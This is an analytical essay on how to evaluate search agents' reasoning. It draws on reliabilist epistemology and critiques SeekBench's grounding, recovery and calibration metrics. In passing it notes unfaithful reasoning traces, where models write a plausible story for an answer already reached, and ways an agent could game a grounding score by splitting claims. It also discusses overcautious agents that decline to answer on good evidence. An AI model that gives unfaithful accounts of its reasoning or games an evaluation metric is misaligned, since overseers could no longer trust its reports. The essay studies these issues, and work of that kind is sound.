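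A harder problem is deciding which process to assess, known as the generality problem. Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions about composers from memory. It gets 855 of 900 right for famous composers, but only 20 of 100 for obscure ones. It then correctly says that Ilse Maren, an obscure composer, came from Latvia. The process was 87.5% reliable if it is defined as recalling facts about composers, but only 20% reliable if it is defined as recalling facts about obscure composers.

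| Description of the process | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Answering questions about composers from memory | 87.5% |
| Answering questions about obscure composers from memory | 20% |
| Answering this one question on this one occasion | 100% |

All three descriptions are true of the same answer. Goldman says we ordinarily describe processes broadly, but has no exact rule for how broadly. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) points out that choosing a description is even harder for language models, since training, retrieval, tools and prompts all allow many descriptions. It suggests a careful reliabilist could specify the process as answering with retrieval under a given set of records, tools and checks. The evaluator would have to fix that description in advance; otherwise they could choose whichever one gave the verdict they wanted.

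Goldman's last case is the closest to the agent that ignores a correction. Jones has accurate childhood memories, but his parents tell him that he had amnesia at seven and that his memories of that time are false. They are lying, but Jones has excellent reason to trust them. He ignores them and goes on believing his memories. Goldman agrees that Jones isn't justified, even though the memories come from a reliable process, and he revises his theory to account for this. Under the revised theory, a belief isn't justified if another reliable process that the believer could and should have used, such as thinking through the evidence already in hand, would have led him to give it up.

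This brings the two sides closer together. A reliabilist who accepts the change can't approve of an agent just because it is usually right. The agent must also respond properly to evidence against its answers.

### What a good process adds to a right answer

In *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good*, Zagzebski (2003) asks why knowledge is better than a belief that merely happens to be true. The reliability of the belief's source does not easily explain the difference. A reliable espresso machine is good because espresso is good, but a tasty cup of espresso is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Likewise, a true belief does not become better because its source usually produces true beliefs.

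Someone who only wants the right answer could use this argument against trace scoring, since there seems to be no reason to look at the machine if we already know the answer is right. Zagzebski instead concludes that we should stop thinking of knowledge as a machine's product. In her view, knowing is more like an act, and people deserve credit for it when they reach the truth through their own good qualities, above all a love of truth. Sosa similarly prefers knowledge to lucky true belief because an apt performance is better, as a performance, than a lucky one.

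It isn't obvious that a language model can love truth or deserve credit, but there is a more practical reason to care about the process that produces its answers. The espresso argument assumes that someone has already tasted the coffee. People usually consult a model because they don't know the answer yet, so the quality of the process is evidence about whether to believe it.

### What each side would test

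Someone who thinks that sound steps matter in themselves will read the reasoning trace and give less credit to an answer that rests on an unsupported step, even if the system is nearly always right.

A reliabilist will want a large set of questions, chosen before seeing the results, that resemble the ones the system will face, and will give little weight to any single trace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, which is success across many uses of a process, from local reliability, which is success in situations closely linked to the one at hand. A benchmark score estimates global reliability. Editing the biography to say "Tartu, Estonia" and rerunning the agent comes closer to testing local reliability, and it also checks for Jones's mistake.

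Traces can still be useful to a reliabilist as evidence. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* uses the term "reliability indicators" for marks of competence that help to justify trust in a program's output. A trace score might be one of these, which could be tested empirically by checking whether agents with better traces also do better on new questions. A trace score that didn't help predict whether answers were true would be worthless to a reliabilist, but someone who values good reasons for their own sake could still want it.

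The two sides would disagree most about a system whose written reasoning was nonsense but which answered 99% of fresh questions correctly and changed its answers appropriately when the evidence changed. The reliabilist has the stronger argument here if the aim is to decide whether to rely on the system's answers. A separate complaint is that the written reasoning would be useless to anyone who needed an explanation.

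### When nobody can mark the answers

The reliabilist's test needs an answer key. Marchal and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Google Research, consider cases without one. They focus on "epistemic AI agents", systems that pursue knowledge without constant human input and change what people and other systems believe. They argue that to deserve trust, such an agent needs demonstrable competence, reasoning that others can check and potentially refute, and habits such as honesty about the limits of its knowledge.

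Epistemic competence in this sense is a high bar. An agent should distinguish between established fact, inference, opinion and speculation. It should keep its knowledge consistent as the world changes. For example, when it learns that there is a new pope, it should also update its beliefs about the Church's views. It should also be able to judge whether other agents that supply it with information are trustworthy.

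Marchal and colleagues say that if agents produce new knowledge, or come to understand important subjects better than people do, evaluators will have to shift from the accuracy of outputs to qualities of the process, such as plausibility, testability and internal consistency. In a footnote, they side with Goldman that an AI system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth, as long as it reliably tracks it. The two positions are compatible if evaluators turn to the process because they can no longer measure reliability directly, rather than because the steps matter in themselves.

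These substitutes are weaker than an answer key, however. A false theory can be perfectly consistent, and a system with more knowledge than its examiners may reach true conclusions that they find implausible. Testability is more promising, because experiments can check a testable claim. Marchal and colleagues also want agents to state the conditions under which their conclusions would no longer hold, and to provide an audit trail of their evidence, tools and criteria. They say that this trail must faithfully describe the agent's reasoning, and that the reasoning models currently write can instead be a plausible story for an answer they had already reached.

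### Keeping a conclusion that one's own assessment rejects

Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that an AI agent can sometimes do better by being epistemically akratic, which means believing something while also believing that your evidence doesn't justify it. This breaks a rule of good reasoning that seems hard to dispute: you should give up a belief if you judge it to be unjustified.

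In Agolli's example, an agent correctly works out that a piece of software has a security flaw. An evaluator with an excellent record finds no particular error but warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts this mistaken warning, yet the agent keeps its conclusion.

That sounds like Jones. A designer could prevent it with what Agolli calls a veto, a rule for withdrawing every conclusion that fails the self-assessment. The best defence of the veto, which Agolli develops from the work of the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, is that an agent can't tell misleading warnings from accurate ones, and since most are accurate, it does best to follow them all.

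But an agent might have an internal signal of whether its reasoning was sound that affects which conclusions it keeps, even though its self-assessment can't use that signal. Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions that have drawn a warning, of which 100 are well-founded and 900 are not. Keeping a well-founded conclusion earns a point, keeping an ill-founded one loses a point, and giving one up scores nothing. An agent that gives up every conclusion scores 0, and one that keeps them all scores −800. If the signal is present for 95% of the well-founded conclusions and 5% of the others, an agent that follows it keeps 95 well-founded conclusions and 45 ill-founded ones, and scores 50.

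For this to work, the signal must be more than nine times as likely to appear for a good conclusion as for a bad one, because there are nine bad conclusions for every good one. In Agolli's example it is 19 times as likely. If it appeared for 15% of the bad conclusions instead of 5%, following it would score 95 − 135 = −40, and the agent should yield to every warning.

Agolli then gives the self-assessment its own information, such as the result of an imperfect check. The self-assessment approves a conclusion if the check is favourable and rejects it otherwise.

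| Internal signal | Self-assessment | Well-founded | Ill-founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

A self-assessment that is usually right can still be wrong in most of the cases where it is used to overrule an agent with different information. Here the self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but the veto makes a difference only in the 101 cases where the agent would otherwise keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. The self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those 101 cases, so imposing the veto cuts the score from 50 to 37.

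The self-assessment is still useful. Among the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 it assessed negatively are ill-founded, compared with 1 of the 39 it assessed positively. Suppose that reporting a good conclusion to others again gains a point, reporting an ill-founded one loses a point, and a perfect check beforehand deducts 0.2 points. Reporting all 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would score 13, while checking them first and reporting only the good ones would score 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. Agolli therefore proposes that a negative self-assessment should trigger scrutiny, but should force withdrawal only if there is evidence that withdrawal improves the agent's judgment in the disputed cases.

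Training the agent to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree wouldn't reliably help, because it might learn to approve every conclusion. A better remedy is to let the agent use the signal while keeping its own checks. The conflict in Agolli's example would then disappear, since even the disputed conclusions are more likely than not to be well-founded.

The numbers are invented, and Agolli says that no existing system has been shown to fit the case. Some evidence supports parts of the case. In one study that Agolli cites, a classifier using a model's internal states separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the model itself gave a score of 0.74. But the classifier detected whether answers were correct, while Agolli's argument depends on a signal that tracks whether the reasoning was sound.

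Even as a possibility, the case is a problem for anyone who grades traces by simple rules. Agolli contrasts the security agent with an auditing agent that decides an invoice was paid twice because two entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. The auditing agent rightly objects to this conclusion in its self-assessment, then ignores the objection. Both traces could show an agent admitting that its conclusion is unjustified and keeping it anyway. To tell the two agents apart, an evaluator would need to know how often each agent's reasoning is sound when it overrules its own self-assessment.

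## Evidence quality and the Reasoning Quality Index

Goldman and Agolli could stipulate what evidence their imagined reasoners had, but anyone assessing a real search agent has to work this out from its trace. Shao and colleagues devised a scheme for this, SeekBench. They label every step of a trace, then use the labels to score the three competencies they had identified. The score for grounding, the Reasoning Quality Index (RQI), is the average share of an agent's reasoning steps that count as grounded in what it has found.

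SeekBench appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and then at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The preprint's abstract describes it as a benchmark of 190 expert-labelled traces. In the conference abstract, Shao and colleagues instead call it an evaluation framework. They use the 190 traces to develop and validate the labels, and a language model to apply them on a larger scale. The conference description is better because the preprint's main results are based on the language model's labels.

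### How SeekBench labels a trace

Each reasoning step has one of four types. In "state assessment", the agent reviews what it knows, usually to identify a gap. In "plan formation", it decides what to do next. In "information synthesis", it draws a conclusion from search results. In "critique and correction", it challenges an earlier claim and proposes a fix. Searches also have four types: an initial query, a refinement of an earlier query, a follow-up on something different, and a repeat.

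For search results, the judge answers two yes-or-no questions. The results are sufficient if they seem to contain the answer to the query. They are clear if they are straightforward and about one subject, and unclear if they are vague or mention several things that could match the query, such as two films with the same title. The evidence state $E$ gives one point for each:

$$E = \text{clarity} + \text{sufficiency}$$

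$E$ is 2 for results that are both clear and sufficient, 1 for results that are only one of these, and 0 for results that are neither.

The judge also decides whether each reasoning step is grounded. It identifies the step's factual claims and looks for a passage in the evidence that supports each one in the same or nearly the same words. If any claim lacks such a passage, the whole step is ungrounded. Repeating something from the question isn't enough, and dates, counts and words like "first" or "only" need explicit support. A step that contains only a plan, with no factual claim, also counts as ungrounded.

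Here is how the labels might look for the opera trace:

| Turn | Reasoning | Type | Grounded | Query | Evidence state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to find out who composed *The Salt Road*. | Plan formation | No | Initial | 2 |
| 2 | The composer is Ilse Maren. Next I need Maren's birthplace. | Information synthesis | Yes | Follow-up | 2 |
| 3 | The biography gives Riga, which is in Latvia. | Information synthesis | Yes | | |

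Two of the three reasoning steps are grounded, so this trace scores 0.67. The ungrounded step is the opening one, which the agent wrote before it had any evidence, so the agent did nothing wrong. An average SeekBench trace has roughly ten steps, of which only three or four are reasoning steps. If the opening step can never be grounded, an agent that grounded all the others would score only about 0.7. Low scores are therefore slightly weaker evidence of poor reasoning than they seem.

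### Separating searching from reading

An agent can get a low RQI because it rarely finds good evidence or because it makes poor use of the evidence it finds. Shao and colleagues separate these by splitting the index according to the evidence state:

$$\text{RQI} = \sum_{k=0}^{2} P(E=k)\;\mathbb{E}[G \mid E=k]$$

Here $P(E=k)$ is the share of steps the agent takes in state $k$. The three shares make up the agent's evidence-quality distribution. $G$ is 1 for a grounded step and 0 for an ungrounded one, so $\mathbb{E}[G \mid E=k]$ is the share of steps in state $k$ that are grounded.

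Suppose two agents take ten reasoning steps each:

| | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | RQI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 steps, 0 grounded | 2 steps, 1 grounded | 4 steps, 3 grounded | 0.4 |
| Agent B | 1 step, 0 grounded | 1 step, 0 grounded | 8 steps, 4 grounded | 0.4 |

For agent A, the sum is 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.4. For agent B, it is 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The agents have the same index, but A has good evidence for only four of its ten steps and uses it well, while B has good evidence for eight and fails to use half of it. A's developers should work on its searches, and B's on how it reads the results.

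The formula also gives a rough idea of how much each agent could gain. If A kept its rates of grounding but had B's evidence, it would score 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.65. If B had A's evidence, it would score only 0.2. These estimates assume that the rates would carry over, but they might not. Perhaps A finds good evidence only for easy questions, and would make more mistakes with equally good evidence for hard ones.

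### What the agents scored

Shao and colleagues tested six agents built on Qwen-2.5-7B. Two were the plain model ("Base") and the same model with a few worked examples in its prompt (few-shot prompting). Other groups had trained the remaining four, Search-R1, ReSearch, ASearcher and DeepResearcher, by reinforcement learning. The agents answered questions from seven datasets. Questions in NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA mostly need one fact, while those in HotpotQA, 2Wiki, MusiQue and Bamboogle need several. GPT-4.1-mini labelled the resulting 28,493 traces, after its labels had agreed substantially with the experts' on the smaller set.

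Before running the tests, Shao and colleagues removed questions that agents had answered correctly without searching, because the model had probably seen the answers in training. They also removed questions where an agent got full marks for a speculative answer while GPT-4.1-mini declined to answer and gave a good reason. One example was "Who developed the CPU?", where "John von Neumann" matched the answer key but the search results didn't identify a single developer. Both exclusions are sensible, but the first would miss questions where an agent remembered the answer and searched anyway.

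The preprint gives these results for answers and for grounding when the agent had at least some good evidence:

| Agent | F1 | Steps grounded in state 1 | Steps grounded in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher | 39.8 | 50% | 55% |
| Search-R1 | 39.3 | 10% | 14% |
| ReSearch | 38.3 | 47–51% | 47–51% |
| Few-shot | 36.0 | 49% | 64% |
| DeepResearcher | 36.0 | 47–51% | 47–51% |
| Base | 33.5 | 49% | 64% |

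The few-shot agent had the highest overall RQI, at 0.27. Search-R1 scored 0.08, although it had the second-highest F1. Shao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the agents better at answering but worse at grounding their reasoning in evidence.

The split by evidence state shows that the two agents score low for different reasons. Search-R1 grounds only 14% of its steps even when the evidence is clear and sufficient, so better searching alone could not raise its RQI above 0.14. The few-shot agent grounds 64% of its steps under the same conditions. Most agents ground about 8% of their steps in state 0. If the few-shot agent does too, its overall score of 0.27 implies that it took between 54% and 66% of its steps in that state. Much of its low score would then come from how often it had little or no evidence to use.

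The evidence that training for correct answers makes grounding worse is weaker. Shao and colleagues describe an inverse relationship between F1 and RQI among the trained agents, but there are only four of these agents, and Search-R1 is an outlier. ASearcher has the best F1 of the four and also grounds the most steps when the evidence is good. The comparison with the few-shot agent is also problematic because the worked examples in its prompt show it how to write its reasoning, which may encourage it to restate evidence without making it better at using that evidence.

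### Why planning scores so badly

The agents did best on information synthesis, where Search-R1 scored 0.63 and ASearcher 0.56. Even the few-shot agent scored only 0.28 on state assessment. Every agent scored below 0.2 on planning, which Shao and colleagues take as a sign that agents fundamentally struggle to break down complex questions and form coherent search strategies.

The labelling rule is at least part of the explanation. "I should look for a biography" is a good plan, but the judge must mark it ungrounded because it contains no factual claim. A plan counts as grounded only if it also mentions something the agent has learned, as in "The composer is Ilse Maren, so I should look for a biography of Maren." The labels don't measure whether a plan is good, so a bad plan that begins with an accurate quotation would be marked grounded.

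An agent's overall planning score also depends on when it plans. ASearcher and ReSearch ground more than half of their planning steps when evidence is clear and sufficient (state 2), yet their overall planning scores are below 0.2. Fewer than 40% of their planning steps can therefore have come in state 2. These agents evidently do most of their planning when they lack good evidence and most need a plan.

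The same ambiguity affects the figures for state 0. Most agents' groundedness there is about 0.07 to 0.09, which means that over 90% of their steps either made no factual claim or made one that the evidence didn't support. Shao and colleagues say this low groundedness indicates little hallucination, but a step that says "I still need the birthplace" gets the same label as one that invents a birthplace.

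One remedy would be to exclude steps without factual claims from the calculation. If an agent takes ten steps, of which five are pure plans and three of the rest are grounded, it scores 0.3 under SeekBench's rule and 0.6 with the plans excluded. Similarly, *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which scores agents on research tasks, reports no score instead of a zero when a record contains no opportunity for the behaviour being measured.

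The mix of steps can strongly affect a model's overall RQI, as Search-R1 illustrates. It scores 0.63 on synthesis but 0.08 overall, so synthesis can make up at most about 13% of its reasoning steps (0.13 × 0.63 ≈ 0.08). Its overall RQI therefore mainly reflects the planning and assessment it writes between searches. If it stopped writing these steps down, its RQI would rise a lot, even if its searches and answers stayed the same.

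### What counts as grounded

The judge's rule is strict about steps that do make factual claims. Suppose the biography said only that Maren was born in Riga, and the agent wrote, "Maren was born in Riga, which is in Latvia." The step is ungrounded because nothing in the evidence supports the claim that Riga is in Latvia, even though most people would accept the reasoning. A similar problem arises if the agent uses Maren's date of birth to work out that the composer was 36 when the opera opened. The inference may be sound, but no passage contains the number 36.

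If a model's memory is unreliable, an evaluator may reasonably be this strict and want every fact to come from a source that a reader can check. But an ungrounded step may still rest on a good reason, just as a belief can in Goldman's account when the person has forgotten the evidence for it.

The rule also penalises longer steps. Suppose the evidence supports each of an agent's claims with 90% probability, independently of the others. A step with one claim has a 90% chance of being grounded, but a step with five has a 59% chance and a step with ten has a 35% chance. An agent could improve its score by splitting the same claims across more steps.

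A step can also be grounded but wrong. If the agent confuses the composer with a painter of the same name and copies the painter's birthplace, the source page still supports the claim. A reader cannot detect the mix-up if the claim is only "Maren was born in Tartu."

Support also doesn't show that the evidence influenced the agent. An agent that was already going to answer Latvia could find the biography, restate it accurately and get a perfect label. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) tries to capture this difference with another pair of labels. Its judge, GPT-5.5, decides whether retrieved evidence substantially shaped the reasoning, or whether the agent relied mainly on prior knowledge and used the evidence to confirm it. These labels are closer to what many people would want to know, but the judge sees only the trace, and an agent might write the same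 words whether the evidence shaped its answer or only confirmed it.

### Do agents with low scores read badly?

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave one agent the reasoning and search results from another agent's traces and asked it to answer without searching further. Search-R1 improved on the original agents' answers by 1.27 F1 points on average, more than any other trained agent. ASearcher, which grounds about four times as many of its steps when the evidence is good, gained 0.33. If Search-R1 were as bad at using evidence as its RQI suggests, it should have done poorly.

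The ranking isn't secure, because each agent worked only on other agents' traces, so the averages cover different material. On the traces from Base and the few-shot agent, which all four trained agents worked on, ReSearch gained slightly more than Search-R1 (2.44 points against 2.30). The answering agent also saw the original agent's reasoning, so it could have used that agent's conclusions as well as its evidence. Still, Search-R1 was clearly good at this task, which Shao and colleagues attribute to its strength in synthesis and its caution about answering. The overall RQI is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent can turn evidence into an answer.

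They also draw a conclusion about Base. Other agents improved most when they worked from Base's traces, by 2.42 points on average, and Shao and colleagues suggest that Base may be collecting high-quality evidence that it then fails to use. But Base had the lowest F1 to begin with, so there was more room for improvement. Adding Search-R1's gains to each agent's original F1 gives a better idea of how useful the traces were:

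| Traces from | Original F1 | Gain when Search-R1 answers | Resulting F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReSearch | 38.3 | +1.7 | 40.0 |
| ASearcher | 39.8 | −0.1 | 39.7 |
| Few-shot | 36.0 | +1.1 | 37.1 |
| Base | 33.5 | +3.5 | 37.0 |
| DeepResearcher | 36.0 | +0.2 | 36.2 |

Search-R1 scores about three points lower with Base's traces than with ReSearch's. Base does seem to fail to make full use of the evidence it finds, as Shao and colleagues say, but that evidence doesn't look especially good.

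### Problems with the evidence states

State 1 covers both evidence that is clear but insufficient and evidence that is sufficient but unclear. Suppose the agent searches for "Ilse Maren birthplace". If it finds only a page about the composer that never mentions a birthplace, it needs to search again. If it finds one page about a composer born in Riga and another about a painter born in Tartu, it may already have everything it needs, as long as it remembers that it is looking for a composer. Two agents with the same number of steps in state 1 could therefore have very different problems, and the evidence-quality distribution would not show the difference.

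A more serious problem is that the judge compares the results with the search query, without access to the original question. In the opera trace, the programme note fully answers the query "Salt Road opera composer", so the agent reaches state 2 after one search. But the original question was about the composer's country of birth, which the note doesn't give. An agent could spend its whole run in state 2 by making easy searches that don't help answer the question. The evidence-quality distribution is useful for measuring whether an agent finds what it searches for, but it doesn't measure progress towards the answer.

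The judge also labels each set of results separately. An agent that finds the right biography and then runs a useless search drops to state 0, even though it could still answer from the biography in its context. This may be one reason a few steps in state 0 count as grounded.

*GroundedVDR* (2026), a benchmark for research questions that start from a video, avoids some of these problems by defining evidence in terms of the question. Web evidence is complete if it supports all the claims that the question requires, partial if it supports some of them, and none if it supports no required claim. The opera question requires two claims, who composed the opera and where that person was born:

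| Evidence found so far | SeekBench, for the latest search | *GroundedVDR*'s categories |
|---|---|---|
| Programme note naming Ilse Maren | 2 | Partial |
| Programme note and biography | 2 | Complete |

"Partial" has a single meaning here, and an agent can't reach "complete" by asking easier questions. However, someone must work out the required claims for every question, whereas SeekBench's judge needs only a query and its results. The list of claims must also allow for different routes to the answer. An agent that finds one page describing *The Salt Road* as the work of "the Latvian-born composer Ilse Maren" needs no further searches. *GroundedVDR* therefore recommends checking whether an agent has established the required information, not whether it repeated an annotator's searches.

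### The Jack Dee case

Shao and colleagues illustrate the difference between accuracy and grounding with a ReSearch agent that was asked, "Who won the first celebrity big brother on channel 5?" The agent found a page that named the comedian Jack Dee as the winner of *Celebrity Big Brother 1*, a British reality show, in March 2001. It then wrote, "I need to clarify which Big Brother series I am referring to", and kept searching. It eventually answered "Jack Dee". Shao and colleagues count this answer as correct, but they describe the reasoning as completely ungrounded and the extra searches as unnecessary.

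Even on their account, this looks more like inefficiency than a lack of support. The step about clarifying the series is ungrounded by definition, because it makes no claim that evidence could support. But the final answer is still grounded if the page about Jack Dee settled the question, even though the agent also ran some pointless searches.

*DeReAct* (2026), which tests a method for making agents more reliable, has Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether the final answer follows from information anywhere in the trace. An agent that finds the answer but keeps searching unnecessarily before giving it can pass this test, though SeekBench would mark it down for the extra searches. Those searches might matter to someone paying for them, but they matter much less to someone who only wants to know whether to trust the answer.

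But the page probably didn't settle the question. The 2001 series that Jack Dee won was on Channel 4 and BBC One. *Celebrity Big Brother* moved to Channel 5 in 2011 with its eighth series, which Paddy Doherty won, so he is the literal answer. The question's writer may have meant the show's first series and simply associated the show with Channel 5. In that case, the question is badly worded and Jack Dee is the right answer.

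Asking which series the question meant was the agent's most sensible next step, whether or not it had noticed the discrepancy about the channel. Its mistake was to answer "Jack Dee" without settling which series was meant. Final-answer accuracy gives it full marks for an answer that is probably wrong, while SeekBench marks down the step where it raised the right doubt.

The evidence state fails here too, because the judge isn't given the original question. The page about Jack Dee is clear and sufficient for a query such as "Celebrity Big Brother 1 winner", and is insufficient only for the original question. The case supports the view that a match with the answer key isn't enough, but for a different reason from the one Shao and colleagues give.

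### From small agents to current systems

Shao and colleagues have good evidence that the six agents they tested rank differently by F1 than by RQI. They also show that these agents often wrote reasoning that didn't explicitly draw on the evidence they had found, even when that evidence was clear and sufficient. It is much less certain that the agents reasoned badly, because many of the ungrounded steps may be harmless plans and Search-R1 did well with other agents' evidence.

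All six agents used the same 7-billion-parameter model to answer short factual questions. Current frontier models are far more capable and often work on much longer tasks, so there is little reason to expect the same scores from them. They might restate evidence more carefully, or they might do more of their reasoning in steps that mention no evidence.

Applying SeekBench to them to find out would also be hard, because their developers often withhold the raw reasoning. Shi and colleagues ran into a related problem when they scored agents' records of work on training language models. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score of six models for whether the evidence backed its claims, at 0.78, but the lowest for whether its experiments answered questions it had written down, at 0.08. Shi and colleagues explain that a model scores low on the experiment measure if its record omits its reasoning, so the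 low score may be due more to omissions in the record than to the experiments themselves.

Summaries of the reasoning would create a different problem for the RQI. SeekBench's judge looks for nearly word-for-word support, so a summary that rounds a date could turn a grounded step into an ungrounded one. A summary that leaves out the planning would raise the score even if the agent searched the same way and reached the same conclusions.

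## Recovering from poor evidence and knowing when to answer

The RQI measures how an agent uses the evidence it has. An agent must also find better evidence when a search fails, which Shao and colleagues call recovery, and decide when it has enough to answer, which they call calibration. These are the other two competencies in SeekBench.

### How soon an agent finds good evidence

The Evidence Recovery Function (ERF) is the share of an agent's $N$ traces that have recovered by turn $t$:

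$$\text{ERF}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}(T_i \le t)$$

$T_i$ is the turn on which trace $i$ recovers, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A trace recovers when it first reaches clear and sufficient evidence (state 2). If three of ten traces recover on turn 1 and two more on turn 3, the ERF is 0.3 on turns 1 and 2 and 0.5 on turn 3. A trace whose first search succeeds counts as recovered even though it had nothing to recover from, so the ERF measures how quickly an agent finds good evidence.

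ASearcher had the best F1 score and recovered best, while DeepResearcher had the lowest F1 of the four trained agents and recovered worst. Shao and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritise adaptive searching. But they also count a trace as recovered if its final answer is correct, regardless of what evidence the agent found. The ERF therefore partly depends on the accuracy they compare it with.

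The preprint's formula for $T_i$ makes this worse:

$$T_i = \min\{t : E_{i,t} = 2 \ \text{ or } \ \text{correct}_i = 1\}$$

The term $\text{correct}_i$ describes the final answer, so it doesn't vary by turn. Taken literally, the definition counts every trace that ends in a correct answer as recovering on turn 1, even if its first four searches found nothing. Shao and colleagues probably meant the turn on which the agent gives the correct answer, since that is how they describe recovery in words.

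Suppose agents A and B search equally well. Each runs ten traces, reaches good evidence on turn 2 in four of them, and always answers on turn 4. In those four traces, each agent gets two answers right. In the other six, A gets three answers right from memory and B gets none.

| What counts as recovery | A: turns 1, 2, 4 | B: turns 1, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence only | 0, 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.4, 0.4 |
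| Good evidence, or giving a correct answer | 0, 0.4, 0.7 | 0, 0.4, 0.4 |
| The formula taken literally | 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |

Only the top row shows that the agents search equally well. Leaving correctness out of the definition would solve both problems.

### Traces that end before they recover

Shao and colleagues also compare types of search by tracking how often the evidence is still poor a given number of turns later. Many traces end while the evidence is still poor, and it is unclear whether it would have improved if the agent had continued. Medical researchers use survival analysis to handle the same problem when patients leave a study early.

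Imagine ten traces with poor evidence. On the next turn two recover, while three others end. Two of the remaining five recover on the turn after that. The Kaplan–Meier method, which Shao and colleagues use, multiplies the shares that fail to recover on each turn, counting only traces that are still running:

$$S(2) = \frac{8}{10} \times \frac{3}{5} = 0.48$$

The method therefore estimates that 52% of traces would recover within two turns if none ended early, although only 40% did. It assumes that traces that ended early would have recovered as often as those that continued, which is doubtful here because the agent chooses when to stop and may stop when its searches are going badly.

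Agents recovered fastest when they refined their queries or asked follow-up questions. Repeating a query barely helped, which was almost inevitable because the same search engine usually returns the same pages for the same query. The results may overstate how much follow-up questions help, because SeekBench's judge ignores the original question, so an agent can be counted as recovering after asking something easier.

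In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using documents that people had labelled as relevant to the original question. They ran six newer open-weight agents on 830 hard questions. Agents tended to find useful evidence early or not at all. Successful runs ended soon afterwards, while failed runs went on much longer without finding what was missing, so persistence alone evidently isn't a sign of good recovery. GLM 5.1 answered 74.1% of questions correctly with a median of 14 searches, and gpt-oss-120b answered 38.0% with a median of 33.

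Liu and colleagues also divide errors by whether the agent had retrieved a document that supports the correct answer. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost the same accuracy, 69.2% and 68.6%. But 52% of Kimi's errors came after it had retrieved such a document, while most of DeepSeek's came when it had not, so better searching would help DeepSeek more.

### Measuring when agents answer

Shao and colleagues judge an agent's timing against an ideal policy: answer if and only if the evidence is in state 2. The calibration error of a trace is

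$$\text{CE} = \sum_{k=0}^{2} P(E=k)\,\bigl|P(\text{answer} \mid E=k) - \pi^*(k)\bigr|$$

where $\pi^*(k)$ is 1 for state 2 and 0 otherwise. An agent's score is the average over its traces. Within a trace, the formula simply gives the share of the agent's decisions that depart from the policy, either by answering too soon or by continuing when the evidence is good.

Here are two invented agents, each with five traces of four decisions:

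| | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty agent | 10 decisions, 3 answers | 5 decisions, 1 answer | 5 decisions, 1 answer | 0.4 |
| Cautious agent | 8 decisions, 0 answers | 3 decisions, 0 answers | 9 decisions, 1 answer | 0.4 |

For the hasty agent, the sum is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4. It answers all five questions, four of them without good evidence. The cautious agent never answers without good evidence, but it answers only one question, and its error is 0.45 × 8/9 = 0.4. The two agents therefore have the same average, even though the first answers too readily and the second too rarely.

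Unlike calibration in the usual sense, SeekBench's measure does not use stated probabilities. An agent that guesses on poor evidence, says it is 10% sure and is right 10% of the time is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, but SeekBench would count each guess as an error.

Shao and colleagues also report overconfidence and overcaution separately. An agent is overconfident in a trace if it answers without ever reaching good evidence, and overcautious if it reaches good evidence but never answers.

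| Agent | Overconfident | Overcautious | CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| Few-shot | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% | 0.309 |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% | 0.305 |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% | 0.302 |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% | 0.319 |

Base and Search-R1 have nearly the same overall error, but Base is overconfident almost three times as often as Search-R1, while Search-R1 is overcautious about six times as often as Base. The separate rates are therefore much more useful than the overall error for choosing between them.

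The four trained agents were overconfident in 35.3% of traces overall. Elsewhere in the preprint, Shao and colleagues give the figure as 76.5%, which is hard to reconcile with their own tables. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for software documentation, cites the higher figure.

Shao and colleagues take the drop from 63.1% to 35.3% as a sign that reinforcement learning teaches agents to match their answers to the evidence. The training could instead make them less willing to answer. The trained agents answered less often than the untrained ones in every evidence state. Search-R1 answered least often, on only 8.5% of turns with good evidence, compared with 19% to 21% for ASearcher and DeepResearcher. General reluctance would reduce overconfident answers even if the agents were no better at recognising good evidence.

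### Is the ideal policy ideal?

The trained agents' answers were correct 31.6% of the time when the evidence was good and 8.4% when they had no supporting evidence. The quality of the evidence therefore helps predict whether an answer is correct, but whether an agent should answer also depends on how bad a wrong answer would be.

Suppose that a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses $c$ points and giving up scores zero. An agent that is right with probability $p$ should answer rather than give up if

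$$p > (1-p)\,c, \quad \text{or} \quad c < \frac{p}{1-p}$$

This gives a threshold of about 0.09 without evidence and 0.46 with good evidence. When $c$ is between these values, the policy is correct about when the agent should answer and when it should give up. Below 0.09, which includes ordinary accuracy scoring, where $c$ is zero, the agent should guess even without evidence. Above 0.46, these agents shouldn't answer even when SeekBench labels their evidence as good.

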